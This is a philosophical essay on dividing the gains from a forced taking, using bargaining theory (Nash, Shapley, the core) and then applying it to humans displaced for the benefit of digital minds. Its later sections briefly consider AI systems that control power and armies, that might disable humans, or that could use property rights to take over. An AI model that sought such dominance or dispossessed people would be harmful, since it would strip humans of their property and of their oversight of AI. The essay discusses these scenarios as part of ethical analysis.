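Suppose the neighbour holds $40, all of it in the field, and the farmer holds $360. She has a tenth of their combined wealth, so she gets $6 of the $60 gain, and the price is $46. If she held $360 and he held $40, she would get $54, and the price of the same field with the same uses would be $94.

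Epstein agrees with Nozick that restoring the owner to his earlier position is not enough. In a later article, *One Step Beyond Nozick's Minimal State* (2005), he holds that the payment for a forced exchange should leave the owner better off in his own judgment. He divides the gains in proportion to wealth, partly because of the incentives this creates. If the state gave everyone an equal part of each gain, people with small holdings would want it to take over more decisions, because they would gain more from public projects than from private ones. Hummel adds that when the shares are fixed in advance, no group can profit by lobbying for a bigger one.

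These are good reasons to fix the shares of a public project in advance, but not to favour the wealthy when one person takes another's field. The farmer and the neighbour have no legislature to lobby, and a fixed rule of half each would also leave them nothing to dispute.

Epstein's other reason is an analogy with a business partnership. If one partner puts in $60,000 and the other $40,000, it seems obvious that they should divide the profits 60 to 40. Fried replies that this is obvious only because each partner could have earned the same return on his money elsewhere. She changes the example so that one partner has a very good idea and the other is the only person willing to put up the $100,000 it needs. Each partner now needs the other, and we can no longer use the sums they contributed to decide how to divide the profits.

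The farmer and the neighbour are like the partners in Fried's second example. Also, most of the farmer's $360 is not in the venture. It may be in a bank or in another village, and he would have harvested the same crop without it. Dividing in proportion to land makes more sense when owners contribute neighbouring plots to one project, as in Lehavi and Licht's scheme, because someone who contributes twice as much land has plausibly contributed twice as much to the project.

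Fried also shows that Epstein's rule can have strange results for taxes. In her example, a hunter whose abilities are worth $10 and a gatherer whose abilities are worth $20 set up a state that costs $100 to run. The hunter becomes a taxi driver and the gatherer becomes a television repairman. Before they pay for the state, the hunter's new position is worth $230 and the gatherer's is worth $260. After subtracting the $100 and what they started with, their combined gain is $360. Epstein's rule gives the hunter a third of this, $120, and the gatherer the other $240. The hunter therefore has to pay the entire $100, although she began with less and still has less.

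A more general criticism is that Epstein and Gauthier each assume there is one correct way to divide the gains from living in society. Fried thinks a unique answer is unlikely. Game theorists often begin with a much weaker requirement, that nobody should get less than he could alone, and that no group should get less than its members could by cooperating only with each other. The divisions that meet this requirement form the core. In the example of the field, the core contains every price from $40 to $100, which includes Epstein's $46, Gauthier's $70 and restoration.

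Fried adds that dividing in proportion to prior holdings may not even be in the core. For example, the farmer might need only one of two equally good fields, whose owners would each accept $40. If Epstein's rule gives both owners part of the $60, the farmer and one owner can do better by leaving the other out. If the farmer pays either owner more than $40, he could offer the other slightly less and both would gain, so the only price in the core is $40.

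In a later article on the same argument, *Proportionate Taxation as a Fair Division of the Social Surplus* (2003), Fried concludes that the argument's assumptions are too implausible for us to take it seriously as a defence of proportionate taxes. That verdict is fair to Epstein's rule but would be too harsh on Gauthier's or Nash's treatment of two people and one field, where the mathematics gives a unique answer if we accept their conditions. Her point about the core shows that we can be rational without accepting them. We need a view about fairness to justify treating the parties equally.

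The lack of a unique answer does not help the defender of restoration, since $40 needs a justification as much as $70 does.

### Ten owners and one developer

For the developer who needs ten plots, each from an owner who would accept $4, we could divide the $60 surplus equally in two ways. We could count the owners together as one side and give them half, which is $30, or $3 each, so the developer would pay $7 a plot. Or we could divide it among all eleven people, since the deal needs every one of them. Each would then get about $5.45, and the developer would pay about $9.45 a plot.

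The Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, counts people separately. We imagine them joining the project one at a time, and credit each person with whatever his arrival adds to the gain. Because the order is arbitrary, we take the average over every possible order. With *n* people, a person's share is:

(sum of what he adds in each order) / (number of orders, *n*!)

In the developer's case, the project needs all eleven people, so the first ten to join add nothing and the last adds the whole $60 surplus. Each person comes last in one-eleventh of the possible orders, so each gets $60/11, or about $5.45. The ten owners together get ten-elevenths of the surplus, and the developer keeps one-eleventh.

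| Rule | Paid for each plot | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | $4.00 | $60.00 |
| In proportion to holdings, if he holds $360 | $4.60 | $54.00 |
| Half to each side | $7.00 | $30.00 |
| Shapley value | $9.45 | $5.45 |

The Shapley value spreads the hold-out's advantage evenly. The last owner to sell could demand $60, and each owner gets $60 multiplied by his chance of being last. Maximising the product of all eleven gains gives the same division.

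The owners' share depends on how many people own the land. If one woman owned all ten plots, there would be two parties and she would get $30. If she gave nine of the plots to nine cousins, the family would get $54.55 for the same land. With a hundred owners, the developer would keep only about 59 cents. But if he faced ten owners and split his business into ten companies, each holding a permit the project needs, there would be twenty parties and the owners would get $30 in total. A fair division should surely not depend on paperwork of this kind.

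The number of people sometimes matters for good reasons. If ten families each have a home on the site, all ten have to move, and they have not divided themselves up to get more money. But their number mainly affects how much they lose, which full compensation already covers. It seems a better default to give half the surplus to the developer and half to the owners to divide among themselves, because then neither side can gain by adding members.

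The Shapley value also differs from the core in how it treats spare owners. The farmer with a choice of two equally good fields adds $60 unless he comes first, so he gets two-thirds of that, or $40. An owner adds $60 only if she comes after the farmer and before the other owner, which happens in one order out of six, so each owner gets $10, even the one whose field he never uses. This is hard to accept as a rule for boundary crossings, because the farmer has not crossed that owner's boundary. But the Shapley value does give some reason to think that the owner of the field he used is due a small share even when he had an alternative.

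### What each side has without a deal

All the rules except the division by holdings start from a disagreement point, which is what each party has if there is no bargain. The calculation for the field assumed that, without a bargain, the neighbour would keep her field and the farmer would stay out. In Nash's model, nobody can affect anyone else's well-being without that person's consent, so the disagreement point is the outcome when the two do not cooperate. But the farmer did affect the neighbour without her consent, so anyone applying these rules has to decide whether the disagreement point should reflect his ability to do so.

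Suppose the farmer could seize the field without paying, but would have to spend $20 on guards, and the struggle would do $10 of damage to the neighbour's other property. Without a deal, he would be $80 better off and she would be $50 worse off. Both would prefer to avoid the fight, so they still have something to bargain over. If she hands over the field peacefully for *p*, his gain compared with fighting is 20 − *p* and hers is *p* + 10. The product of these gains is largest when *p* is 5. The same formula that gave her $70 now gives her $5 for a field she values at $40.

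| What happens without a deal | Price under the Nash solution |
|---|---|
| The farmer stays out | $70 |
| The farmer stays out and the neighbour rents to someone else for $70 | $85 |
| The farmer takes the field and pays $40 | $40 |
| The farmer takes the field by force, at a cost to both | $5 |
| The farmer takes the field by force, at no cost to either beyond her loss of it | $0 |

In this table, restoration results from one disagreement point. If the law lets the farmer take the field for $40, he gets the whole surplus without a deal, and there is nothing left to divide.

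A rule for dividing gains doesn't determine which row to use. But if the division is supposed to set what the farmer owes for ignoring the neighbour's right, it would be odd to start from a situation in which he has already ignored it. Gauthier gave another reason for excluding threats. He argued that people who agree to something only because others would otherwise hurt them have no reason to keep the agreement once the threat is gone. He therefore doesn't allow bargainers to improve their starting positions by making others worse off.

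People who appeal to rights can still disagree about how well off people would be on their own. Fried reports Epstein's view that for the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a ruler has to leave his subjects only as well off as they would be in a war of all against all. This disagreement point is so low that a ruler could meet it while taking almost everything people gain from civilisation. Epstein thinks Locke's ruler must meet the same minimum but may not take the rest of the gains, although Locke never explained how people should share them.

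Fried gives the example of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who earned $20 million a year. Alone on a desert island, he would have had no ice, other players or audience, so by that comparison nearly all of his income is a gain from living with other people. Nozick suggested comparing such a person's position with what the most talented people could earn if they left to form their own society. If Gretzky could have earned $15 million there, only $5 million would be open to division. An equal share of the gains would therefore be about four times as large under the first comparison as under the second.

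The disagreement point is fairly clear in the case of the field, because the two people already live under the same laws and we know what the neighbour would have done with her land. It is less clear when the crossing changes the whole economy, because we then have to ask how everyone would have lived without it.

### When the gain is a million times the loss

So far we have usually assumed that a dollar is worth the same to both sides. That is reasonable for $60, but not for a gain large enough to change people's lives completely. Suppose the victims together hold 1 unit of wealth and the takers hold nothing. After the crossing, the total is *W*, which may be a million or a trillion. The victims receive *x* and the takers keep *W* − *x*. Restoration means that *x* is 1.

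We assume that the takers value wealth linearly, so each unit is worth as much to them as the last, while the victims value it logarithmically. Each doubling of the victims' wealth adds the same amount to their welfare, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Their gain in welfare is ln *x* − ln 1, or ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. We count the victims as one party and the takers as another, and take "no crossing" as the disagreement point.

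The Nash solution maximises the product:

ln *x* × (*W* − *x*)

At the largest product, the slope is zero:

(*W* − *x*) / *x* − ln *x* = 0

Multiplying by *x* and rearranging gives:

*x*(1 + ln *x*) = *W*

If *W* is a million, *x* is about 81,000, or 8.1% of the total. If *W* is a trillion, *x* is about 39 billion, or 3.9%. We can check the first answer by giving the victims 1% more, or about 810 units. This raises their welfare gain and lowers the takers' gain by roughly 0.09% each, so neither side's proportional gain from a small shift would outweigh the other's proportional loss.

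Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, we need each side's largest possible gain. The victims would gain ln *W* if they received everything, and the takers would gain *W* − 1 if they paid only restoration. Equal fractions means:

ln *x* / ln *W* = (*W* − *x*) / (*W* − 1)

This gives the victims about 14% of a million and about 9% of a trillion. In both cases, the percentage falls as *W* grows but the amount rises. Even at 3.9%, the victims end up with 39 billion times what they had.

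A third approach is to maximise total welfare, provided that no victim ends up worse off. We now have to compare the two sides' welfare, which the other two rules avoid. Let *k* be the welfare that the takers get from each unit, measured on the same scale as the victims'. The total gain is:

ln *x* + *k*(*W* − *x*)

Moving slightly more to the victims raises their welfare by 1/*x* per unit and lowers the takers' by *k* per unit. The victims' gain per unit is 1 at *x* = 1 and smaller at every higher level. So if *k* is at least 1, any payment beyond restoration lowers total welfare, and the best permitted payment is exactly 1. If *k* is greater than 1, total welfare would be higher if the victims received less than 1, and only the condition that nobody ends up worse off rules this out.

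If the takers are less efficient, the victims get more than restoration. If *k* is 0.01, the total is largest when *x* is 100. But the victims get 100 whether *W* is a million or a trillion, so this approach does not give them a share that grows with the gain.

Someone who compares the two sides' welfare could instead ask that both sides gain *equally*. With *k* equal to 1, this requires ln *x* = *W* − *x*. The victims are so much harder to benefit that they must get nearly everything, leaving the takers about 14 units out of a million.

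| Rule | Victims get, if *W* is a million | Victims get, if *W* is a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare, *k* at least 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash solution | 81,000 (8.1%) | 39 billion (3.9%) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | 142,000 (14%) | 88 billion (9%) |
| Equal gains in welfare, *k* equal to 1 | all but 14 | all but 28 |

Epstein's rule fails in this example because the takers began with nothing, so they would get none of the gain. If the takers had begun with 99 units and the victims with 1, the victims would get 1% of *W*, regardless of how anyone valued wealth.

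Most of the other percentages depend heavily on the assumed utilities. If the victims also valued wealth linearly, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would both give them half. But if there is a limit to how well off wealth can make them, and their gain is 1 − 1/*x*, then doubling their wealth gives them half of all the welfare they could gain from it, and multiplying it by a hundred gives them 99%. Both rules then set *x* at the square root of *W*, so the victims get 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%, and a million out of a trillion, or 0.0001%.

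We can also reverse the assumption, so that the victims value wealth linearly and the takers, who now begin with 1 unit of their own, value it logarithmically. The Nash solution then gives the victims about 92% of a million, even though nothing has changed about who owned what or who crossed whose boundary.

Someone who uses the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cannot defend the victims' small shares by saying that the takers get more good out of the wealth, since neither method compares one side's welfare with the other's. If each unit of wealth gave the takers only a billionth as much welfare, both methods would divide the wealth exactly as before. The takers get large shares because each extra unit adds as much to their welfare as the last, however small that amount is. If efficiency matters, we should use total welfare and accept that it may give the victims nothing beyond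 restoration. If efficiency does not matter, it is hard to see why this constant benefit from extra wealth should entitle the takers to 92% instead of half.

The number of parties also matters, as it did for the ten plots. Suppose ten victims each hold a tenth of a unit, value multiples of their own holding logarithmically, and bargain separately with a single group of takers. Maximising the product of all eleven parties' gains gives the victims about 43% of a million together, instead of the 8.1% they would get as one party. If the victims form one party and ten equal groups of takers bargain separately, the victims get about 1.1%. Treating each side as one party at least prevents the takers from reducing what they owe by increasing their numbers.

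## Would humans displaced for the benefit of digital minds be owed a share?

Some future computers may run minds with feelings, desires and perhaps rights. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes these digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now. If they come to exist, they might gain so much from land and energy that someone proposes displacing humans for their benefit.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, an imagined being that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total welfare, seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster, and Nozick took this as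 an objection to it.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Several concern energy use and speed. Anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind in moments. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer chips also work millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

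Digital minds could also differ from humans in what they enjoy or want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance, and without boredom. Its pleasures might also exceed any a human brain can feel. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could have very strong desires, or one that is very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. If welfare includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, a digital mind might have more of these than any human. It would also be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing welfare.

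*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, points out that easy copying shows only that digital minds could be numerous, not that each would use resources efficiently. Experts also doubt that minds with enormous individual welfare will soon account for much of digital minds' total welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what share of that total would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. But the question leaves out a mind that lives as well as a human on a hundredth of the energy, which would also be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense.

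### A compromise between two extremes

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing the resources of the future:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a utilitarian, the 0.01% policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it may also be at least 90% as good for ordinary humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

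If each side would otherwise have an even chance of getting everything or nothing, and getting nothing counts as zero, the gamble is worth 50% of the best outcome to each side. The 0.01% policy is worth at least 90% to both. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the policy because it hedges against moral error, respects different moral views, and is politically practical. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly treats partial moral agreement followed by trade or compromise as the most likely route to a very good future.

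None of these reasons is that humans should be compensated for something they have lost. A compromise can be wise even if it leaves one side worse off than it had a right to be. Whether 0.01% would also compensate humans depends on how much they would lose.

### Does 0.01% restore what humans had?

If everything humans hold today counts as 1 and everything there will be to divide counts as *W*, the policy gives humans *W*/10,000. They get half of what they had if *W* is 5,000, and exactly what they had, which is restoration, if *W* is 10,000. The payment includes a share of the gains only when *W* is greater than 10,000.

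Suppose humans value wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them. The policy then gives them this fraction of the most they could gain:

ln(*W*/10,000) / ln *W*

If their welfare instead levels off, so that their gain from holding *x* is 1 − 1/*x*, the fraction is much larger.

| *W* | Humans receive | Fraction of greatest gain, logarithmic | Fraction of greatest gain, levelling off |
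|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 million | 100 | 33% | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 67% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ | 90% | over 99.99% |

With logarithmic welfare, *W* has to be extraordinarily large for the figure to reach 90%. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that unowned resources in the solar system could increase the available energy about a billionfold. If wealth grew in proportion, the figure would be 56%. Adding a billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars like the Sun, would bring *W* to 10²⁹ but raise the figure to only 86%.

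These percentages are measured from humans' present position, while the 90% estimate may be measured from a worse one. If zero is set at the welfare of people with a hundredth of what we have now, the logarithmic figures rise to 50% for a million and 71% for a trillion, still well short of 90%.

Shulman and Bostrom do not say how human welfare depends on wealth. The Arb Research post supposes that they rely on each extra unit of resources adding less to welfare. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier allowed that humans might find new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely well. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* supports this possibility by arguing that, although larger mansions soon stop adding much to anyone's life, the number of years a person could live increases almost in proportion to the energy they control. If the billionth year is worth as much as the first, 0.01% of the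 resources gives humans only about 0.01% of what they could have gained.

Humans can receive a low percentage and still be compensated. If *W* is a million, 0.01% leaves them with 100 times what they had, though this is only a third of their greatest possible gain in welfare. But someone who thinks $41 is too little for the neighbour's field has reason to think 0.01% is too little as well. With logarithmic human welfare, the Nash solution gave the victims a percentage hundreds of times as large.

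Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) suggests several minimum levels for humans, with a weaker case for each higher one. The lowest is that everyone should have a fantastically good life. Each person might also get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and present humanity as a whole might control something like 10%. For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each is 0.0008% of the total, which restores them as a group only if *W* is at least 125,000. A 10% share does so once *W* reaches 10.

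Restoring the wealth of humans as a group would not restore every individual's wealth. If people divided the 0.01% equally, someone who had owned 1,000 times the average would be poorer than before until *W* reached 10 million. Compensation in Nozick's sense is owed to each person whose boundary is crossed, so an equal payment to everyone could undercompensate some people and pay others for land they never owned.

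### Worse off than in which future?

So far the baseline has been what humans hold today. Nozick asked whether it should instead be what the victim would otherwise have gone on to have, and over centuries the two could differ enormously. If human wealth grew by 2% a year without digital minds, it would be about 400 million times its present size after 1,000 years, though growth might stop long before then. Even if *W* were a trillion, the 0.01% policy would give humans only 100 million times their present wealth. The policy restores humans to this second baseline only if they would otherwise have had no more than a ten-thousandth of *W*.

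The most demanding baseline is a future in which humans keep everything. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a 0.01% payment might be 90% as good for humans as that future. The payment would therefore leave humans worse off than the baseline, so it would not fully compensate them. If humans always benefit from having more, only the whole of *W* would fully compensate them, and there would be no surplus to share.

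Whether humans can claim this baseline depends on how the wealth is produced. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to produce much of it. If those minds have rights, humans could keep everything only by taking the minds' work without paying for it. Humans could not then claim *W* as their baseline, just as the farmer could not count a harvest from forced labour as part of what he would otherwise have had.

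But suppose machines with no feelings or rights could produce the same wealth. The machines' owners could have kept it without wronging anyone. If a government seized the machines and gave their output to super-beneficiaries, the owners would lose that output, not just the value of their land before the machines existed. In this case, the 90% estimate counts against the policy.

Future humans raise a different problem, because displacing a large population would change who meets whom and which children are born. Shulman and Bostrom mention these "butterfly effects" when they discuss whether creating super-beneficiaries would harm later generations. Someone born in 2150 who would never have existed without the displacement cannot say that it left him worse off. But if digital minds took his house in 2180, he could say that this left him worse off, since he would already exist. He might also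 inherit his grandparents' unpaid claim, which would be worth much more if it included a share of the gains than if it covered only their house.

### Whose land, and whose stars?

Humans have the strongest claim to a share when others take their existing property, such as homes, farms and power stations. Shulman and Bostrom note that many deontological theories, which judge some acts wrong even when they do more good than harm, forbid us to redistribute other people's possessions. If digital minds take a farm because they can use it better, they do what the farmer did to his neighbour. They could also give humans a share and still keep almost everything. If *W* is a million, giving humans 2 instead of 1 would reduce what the digital minds keep from 999,999 to 999,998.

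But most of *W* might not come from anything humans own. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, to lie in outer space. As with the painter who could have used the hill across the road, the surplus from displacing humans is only what digital minds gain by having human land as well. Suppose *W* is a trillion, and leaving the Earth to its inhabitants would reduce it by 1,000. Displacing them then creates a surplus of 999 after restoration. Half of that surplus is about 500, whereas half of *W* would be 500 billion.

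If digital minds cannot leave the Earth without human land, factories and fuel, all their later wealth would depend on what humans held at the start, and humans could claim a share of far more than 1,000. But if the companies that owned the factories sold them voluntarily, they would already have been paid. A family later evicted from a village that was not needed for the expansion could claim only part of what its own land added.

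Humans might also claim to own the stars. If nobody owns distant resources, Nozick's proviso would require digital minds only to compensate others for their losses, and humans who could never have reached another galaxy lose almost nothing when digital minds use it. If humanity jointly owns space, as the two herders in Cohen's objection might have owned their pasture, digital minds would need permission to use it, and humans could ask for a price.

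The law has not settled which view is right. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* reports that lawyers have traditionally read the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space, as forbidding all appropriation, but that others argue it binds only states or allows people to own materials once they have removed them. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, finds that ownership of space resources lacks a stable legal foundation. Even if space resources were jointly owned, it would not follow that humans are the only owners, because digital minds created on Earth could claim to belong to the same community.

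In *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, describes people receiving sellable claims on space. One commenter puts each claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, so eight billion people would own most of it. If digital minds then wanted a galaxy, they would have to buy it. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the claims, much as a few Russians gained control of state companies after ordinary people sold their shares cheaply in the 1990s. The article proposes forbidding people to sell their claims. This would protect people who might sell too soon, but it would also stop someone with no use for a distant galaxy from exchanging it for something he wants.

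*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing resources by place. Ordinary human values would govern the region near the Earth and more exotic values would govern distant galaxies, with supporters of each getting perhaps 99% of what they want. If both sides accepted this, nobody would need to displace humans. In a comment on the proposal, its author gives the arrangement only a 5–10% chance. Still, the less the Earth adds to *W*, the harder it is to justify taking the planet from people who want to stay.

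### Efficiency and numbers

Super-beneficiaries could say that they need the resources more. If a unit of energy gives a human one unit of welfare and a digital mind 1,000, each unit of energy that humans receive in compensation lowers total welfare by 999. This objection counts against restoration as well as a share of the gains, as it did in the case of the clinic on the neighbour's field.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) offers a reason to reject the idea that digital minds are entitled to more because they would enjoy it more. It draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person in the political sense is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. The paper argues that an AI system could be such a person even if it felt nothing. But on this view, wanting something more strongly does not give a citizen a stronger claim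 to it. The state distributes things that citizens need whatever their aims, such as rights and income, and does not measure how much each citizen enjoys them. A digital mind that enjoyed its income 1,000 times as much as a human would not be entitled to more.

This reply removes the advantage digital minds would have from efficiency, but not the one they would have from numbers. If digital persons outnumbered humans by 9,999 to one, an equal division would give humans 0.01% in total. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not propose an equal division, because they think persons so different from us would need different terms. Shulman and Bostrom worry that rapid copying could drive an equal basic income below what a human needs to survive. They suggest limits on copying, such as requiring whoever makes a new mind to set aside enough money to support it.

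The Arb Research post replies that a fair state need not pay everyone the same. Many countries pay disabled people extra because their needs are greater, and humans could receive a larger income than digital minds for the same reason. This would protect a human who had never owned anything, but it would not compensate a landowner for the land itself.

Compensation depends on who held a thing before someone took it. If a thousand hungry farmers planted the neighbour's field, each would get a small part of the harvest, but together they would still owe her at least $40. Similarly, digital minds might be entitled to most of a public fund because there are so many of them, without being entitled to take a human's house.

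### Who would have to pay?

Suppose a company evicts a town, builds a data centre on the site and fills it with super-beneficiaries. The company has crossed the townspeople's boundaries, but the digital minds have taken nothing and may never have heard of the town. Many displacements could happen this way, since the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected companies to produce most early digital minds (a median estimate of 65%) and governments to produce 15%.

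The company clearly owes the townspeople full compensation. Whether it also owes them a share of the gains is less clear if it has given all the proceeds to the digital minds. If takers owed a share only of what they kept, the company could avoid paying one by giving the gains to minds it had created. It would be better to take the share out of the proceeds before anyone receives them.

If this has not happened, the townspeople may have to claim against the digital minds. Under the rule the Washington court quoted in the egg-washing machine case, innocent digital minds might owe rent but could keep their gains. Once they know that the land belongs to other people, however, their use is no longer innocent, and they would owe what anyone owes for knowingly using another person's land, at least if they were free to leave or pay.

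A digital mind might answer that it would not exist without the displacement. It did not choose to exist, and we do not usually hold children responsible for debts their parents ran up to have them. But creditors can often claim against a dead parent's estate before the children inherit. Similarly, the townspeople could have a claim on the land and its proceeds without the digital minds owing anything from their own later work. If collecting the claim meant shutting the minds down, though, it would be right to wait or make the company pay.

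One could argue that creating a happy mind benefits nobody, because the mind would not otherwise have existed to miss anything. On that view, the minds' existence is not a gain to share with the townspeople, but it is also not a benefit that could justify evicting them. Someone who defends the eviction by pointing to the happy lives it makes possible is counting those lives as a gain, and should also count them when the townspeople ask for a share.

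Humans could also owe AI systems compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems may deserve it for restrictions that protect the public, and that well-behaved systems may deserve it for the great benefits they bring. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems ownership of the computers they run on and of their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned. Shutting down such a system to reuse its hardware would then cross its boundary.

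Debts between humans and digital minds should offset each other only when the same two parties owe them. If a company owed a digital mind 60 for unpaid work and the mind owed the company 100 for land, the company should receive only 40. But a farmer who never employed a digital mind should receive the full 100 for his land, even if other humans owe digital minds for unpaid work.

### What bargaining power can and cannot settle

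Humans and digital minds could try to settle these questions by negotiating. Shulman and Bostrom consider a contractarian approach, which weighs each being's interests according to what it could obtain in a hypothetical bargain. Super-beneficiaries would then not get everything merely because they benefit most. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak regardless of their bargaining power.

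The result of a bargain would depend heavily on when it was made. While humans control the electricity supply, they could demand nearly everything in return for keeping digital minds running. Once digital minds control the electricity and the armies, they might offer humans only enough to avoid a fight. The humans' land is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from either bargain what they are owed for it. Digital minds' military power would not reduce their debt to humans, just as the farmer's ability to seize the field did not reduce his debt to the neighbour.

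If digital minds could own property, they might buy what they want instead of taking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law could trap humans and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice is to disable or destroy the other, whatever the other side does. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides could gain from many small trades. The two sides could then negotiate prices themselves, which Nozick preferred to an official estimate. But if millions of humans offered similar land, competition could push the price down to restoration, as it could when several neighbours had fields for rent.

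Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems with property would have a reason to respect ours, because if taking property became normal, each of them would have to fear losing its own. An interview with him, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), discusses a difficult case for this argument, the British settlers in Tasmania, who took the island from its inhabitants but kept property rights among themselves. *On Owning Galaxies* raises a similar doubt, that AI systems might respect one another's property but have no reason to uphold ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for giving digital people property rights but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over.

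Even AI systems that could safely take everything might spare humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would give up little by letting humanity survive and flourish within some limited resources. Humans might do well under this arrangement, but their share would be a gift, which the AI could reduce or attach conditions to. If they were instead owed payment for their land, they would have grounds for complaint if it stopped.

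A share could also be hard to collect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines Earl on Earth making a deal with Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. If Andy breaks his promise, Earl may not find out for two million years. The article proposes sending a powerful AI with every spacecraft to enforce property rights and, if people wish, contracts. Unless something like this works, 0.01% of the resources near Earth would be worth much more to displaced humans than a promise of 0.01% of everything.

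### Protecting humans without compensating them

The philosopher Frank Hong defends a share for humans that does not depend on what they owned or who took it. He starts from a problem for many theories of welfare. If we replace one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each 100 times as well off, total and average welfare both rise. Even prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, counts this as an improvement. We could repeat the step until we had replaced every human.

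Hong's alternative, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off *groups*. In one version, we add up the welfare of all humans and take the square root, do the same for all super-beneficiaries, and add the two results. The larger a group's total welfare already is, the less a further unit adds. If super-beneficiaries are *k* times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans this fraction of the resources:

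1 / (*k* + 1)

When *k* is 1,000, humans get about 0.1%. When it is 10,000, they get about 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

The result also depends on how we divide beings into groups. With logarithms, humans would be left with 90% if there were nine human groups and one group of super-beneficiaries. Hong thinks the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in welfare, and that we should use our judgments about particular cases to identify them. He also admits that his view can favour a small group of royalty over a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, if that population has more total welfare.

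The theory ignores what people held before, so it can give them less than restoration would. If super-beneficiaries are a million times as efficient as humans and *W* is 100,000, the square-root version gives humans about 0.1, a tenth of what they had. In other cases it gives them much more than they could claim as compensation, and would do so even if they had owned nothing.

Group prioritarianism also protects humans as a group, but not necessarily each human. Suppose digital minds evict a million people, leaving them worse off for the rest of their lives, and then make a million other humans happier by the same amount. The total welfare of humans is unchanged, so under group prioritarianism there is nothing to correct. The evicted people would still be owed compensation, and they could also ask for a share of anything the digital minds gained from the land.
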